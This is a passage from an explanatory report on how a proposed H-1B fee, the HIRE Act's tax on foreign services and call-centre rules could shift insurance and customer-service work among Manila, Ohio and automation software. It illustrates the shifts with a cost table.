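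Some American measures conflict with each other. A proposed fee of $103,265 for an H-1B visa, which lets companies bring skilled foreigners to the United States, could encourage them to send the work abroad, according to *US H-1B fee proposal may slow Indian IT hiring, push work offshore* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). A bank that can't afford to bring a programmer from Bangalore to New York may employ her in Bangalore, and the HIRE Act would then tax it for doing so.

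### Would the jobs come home or go to software?

A rule against foreign workers makes both hiring at home and automating more attractive. AnswerConnect, which answers calls for other businesses, warned the FCC that most companies would choose AI, according to the trade publication CX Dive. AnswerConnect sells service by people, so it has an interest in rules that favour them over software.

In the earlier cost comparison, the disputed claim cost $40 to handle in Ohio and $30 in Manila when AI helped both examiners. The HIRE Act would raise the Manila figure to about $47 for a profitable insurer. Whether the warning came true would then depend on how much it cost to have an American company's software do the work, including the checking.

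| Cost of machine plus checking | Who does the task without the tax | Who does the task with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | Manila examiner | Ohio examiner |
| $35 | Manila examiner | Machine |
| $10 | Machine | Machine |

The tax moves the job to Ohio only if the machine costs more than $40. If the machine costs between $30 and $40, the tax moves the job from Manila to the machine instead. An insurer with no taxable profit would face only the 25% tax, which would raise Manila's cost to $37.50. The insurer would still not move the job to Ohio, but it would replace the Manila worker with a machine that cost $35.

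Large pay gaps make automation more likely, because a machine is then more likely to cost less than an American worker. Crenshaw cites an FCC figure that salaries in the United States are more than 20 times those in some other countries. The gap with the Philippines is smaller, with American call-centre workers earning 1.5 to 12 times as much as Philippine ones, according to figures Rogelberg gives. A shortage of trained staff could also push companies towards software. Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) criticises the HIRE Act for taxing foreign services before enough Americans have the training to replace them.

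Supporters expect companies to hire. In his *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC's chairman notes that many providers already use only American call centres or have committed to doing so, and that the cable company Charter is bringing home the call-centre jobs of a company it acquired. He also argues that foreign call centres have brought confusing service and security risks. Even if it hired nobody, a company that replaced its Manila agents with software in Ohio would keep customers' details out of a foreign call centre.

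The Senate's call-centre bill, which the union CWA supports, would require companies that use AI for customer service to disclose this and to transfer customers to a person in the United States when they ask. If 300 of every 1,000 callers asked, a company would need enough American staff to take those calls, however cheap its software was. In a survey that AnswerConnect ran with the polling firm OnePoll, 83% of 6,000 adults preferred to speak to a person, but fewer may ask for one if the software solves their problem quickly.

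The right to a person protects only work that involves customers. When an insurer replaces data-entry clerks in Manila with software, there is no caller to ask for a clerk in Ohio. The HIRE Act would tax the insurer for paying the clerks but not for paying an American software company, and it includes no similar right.
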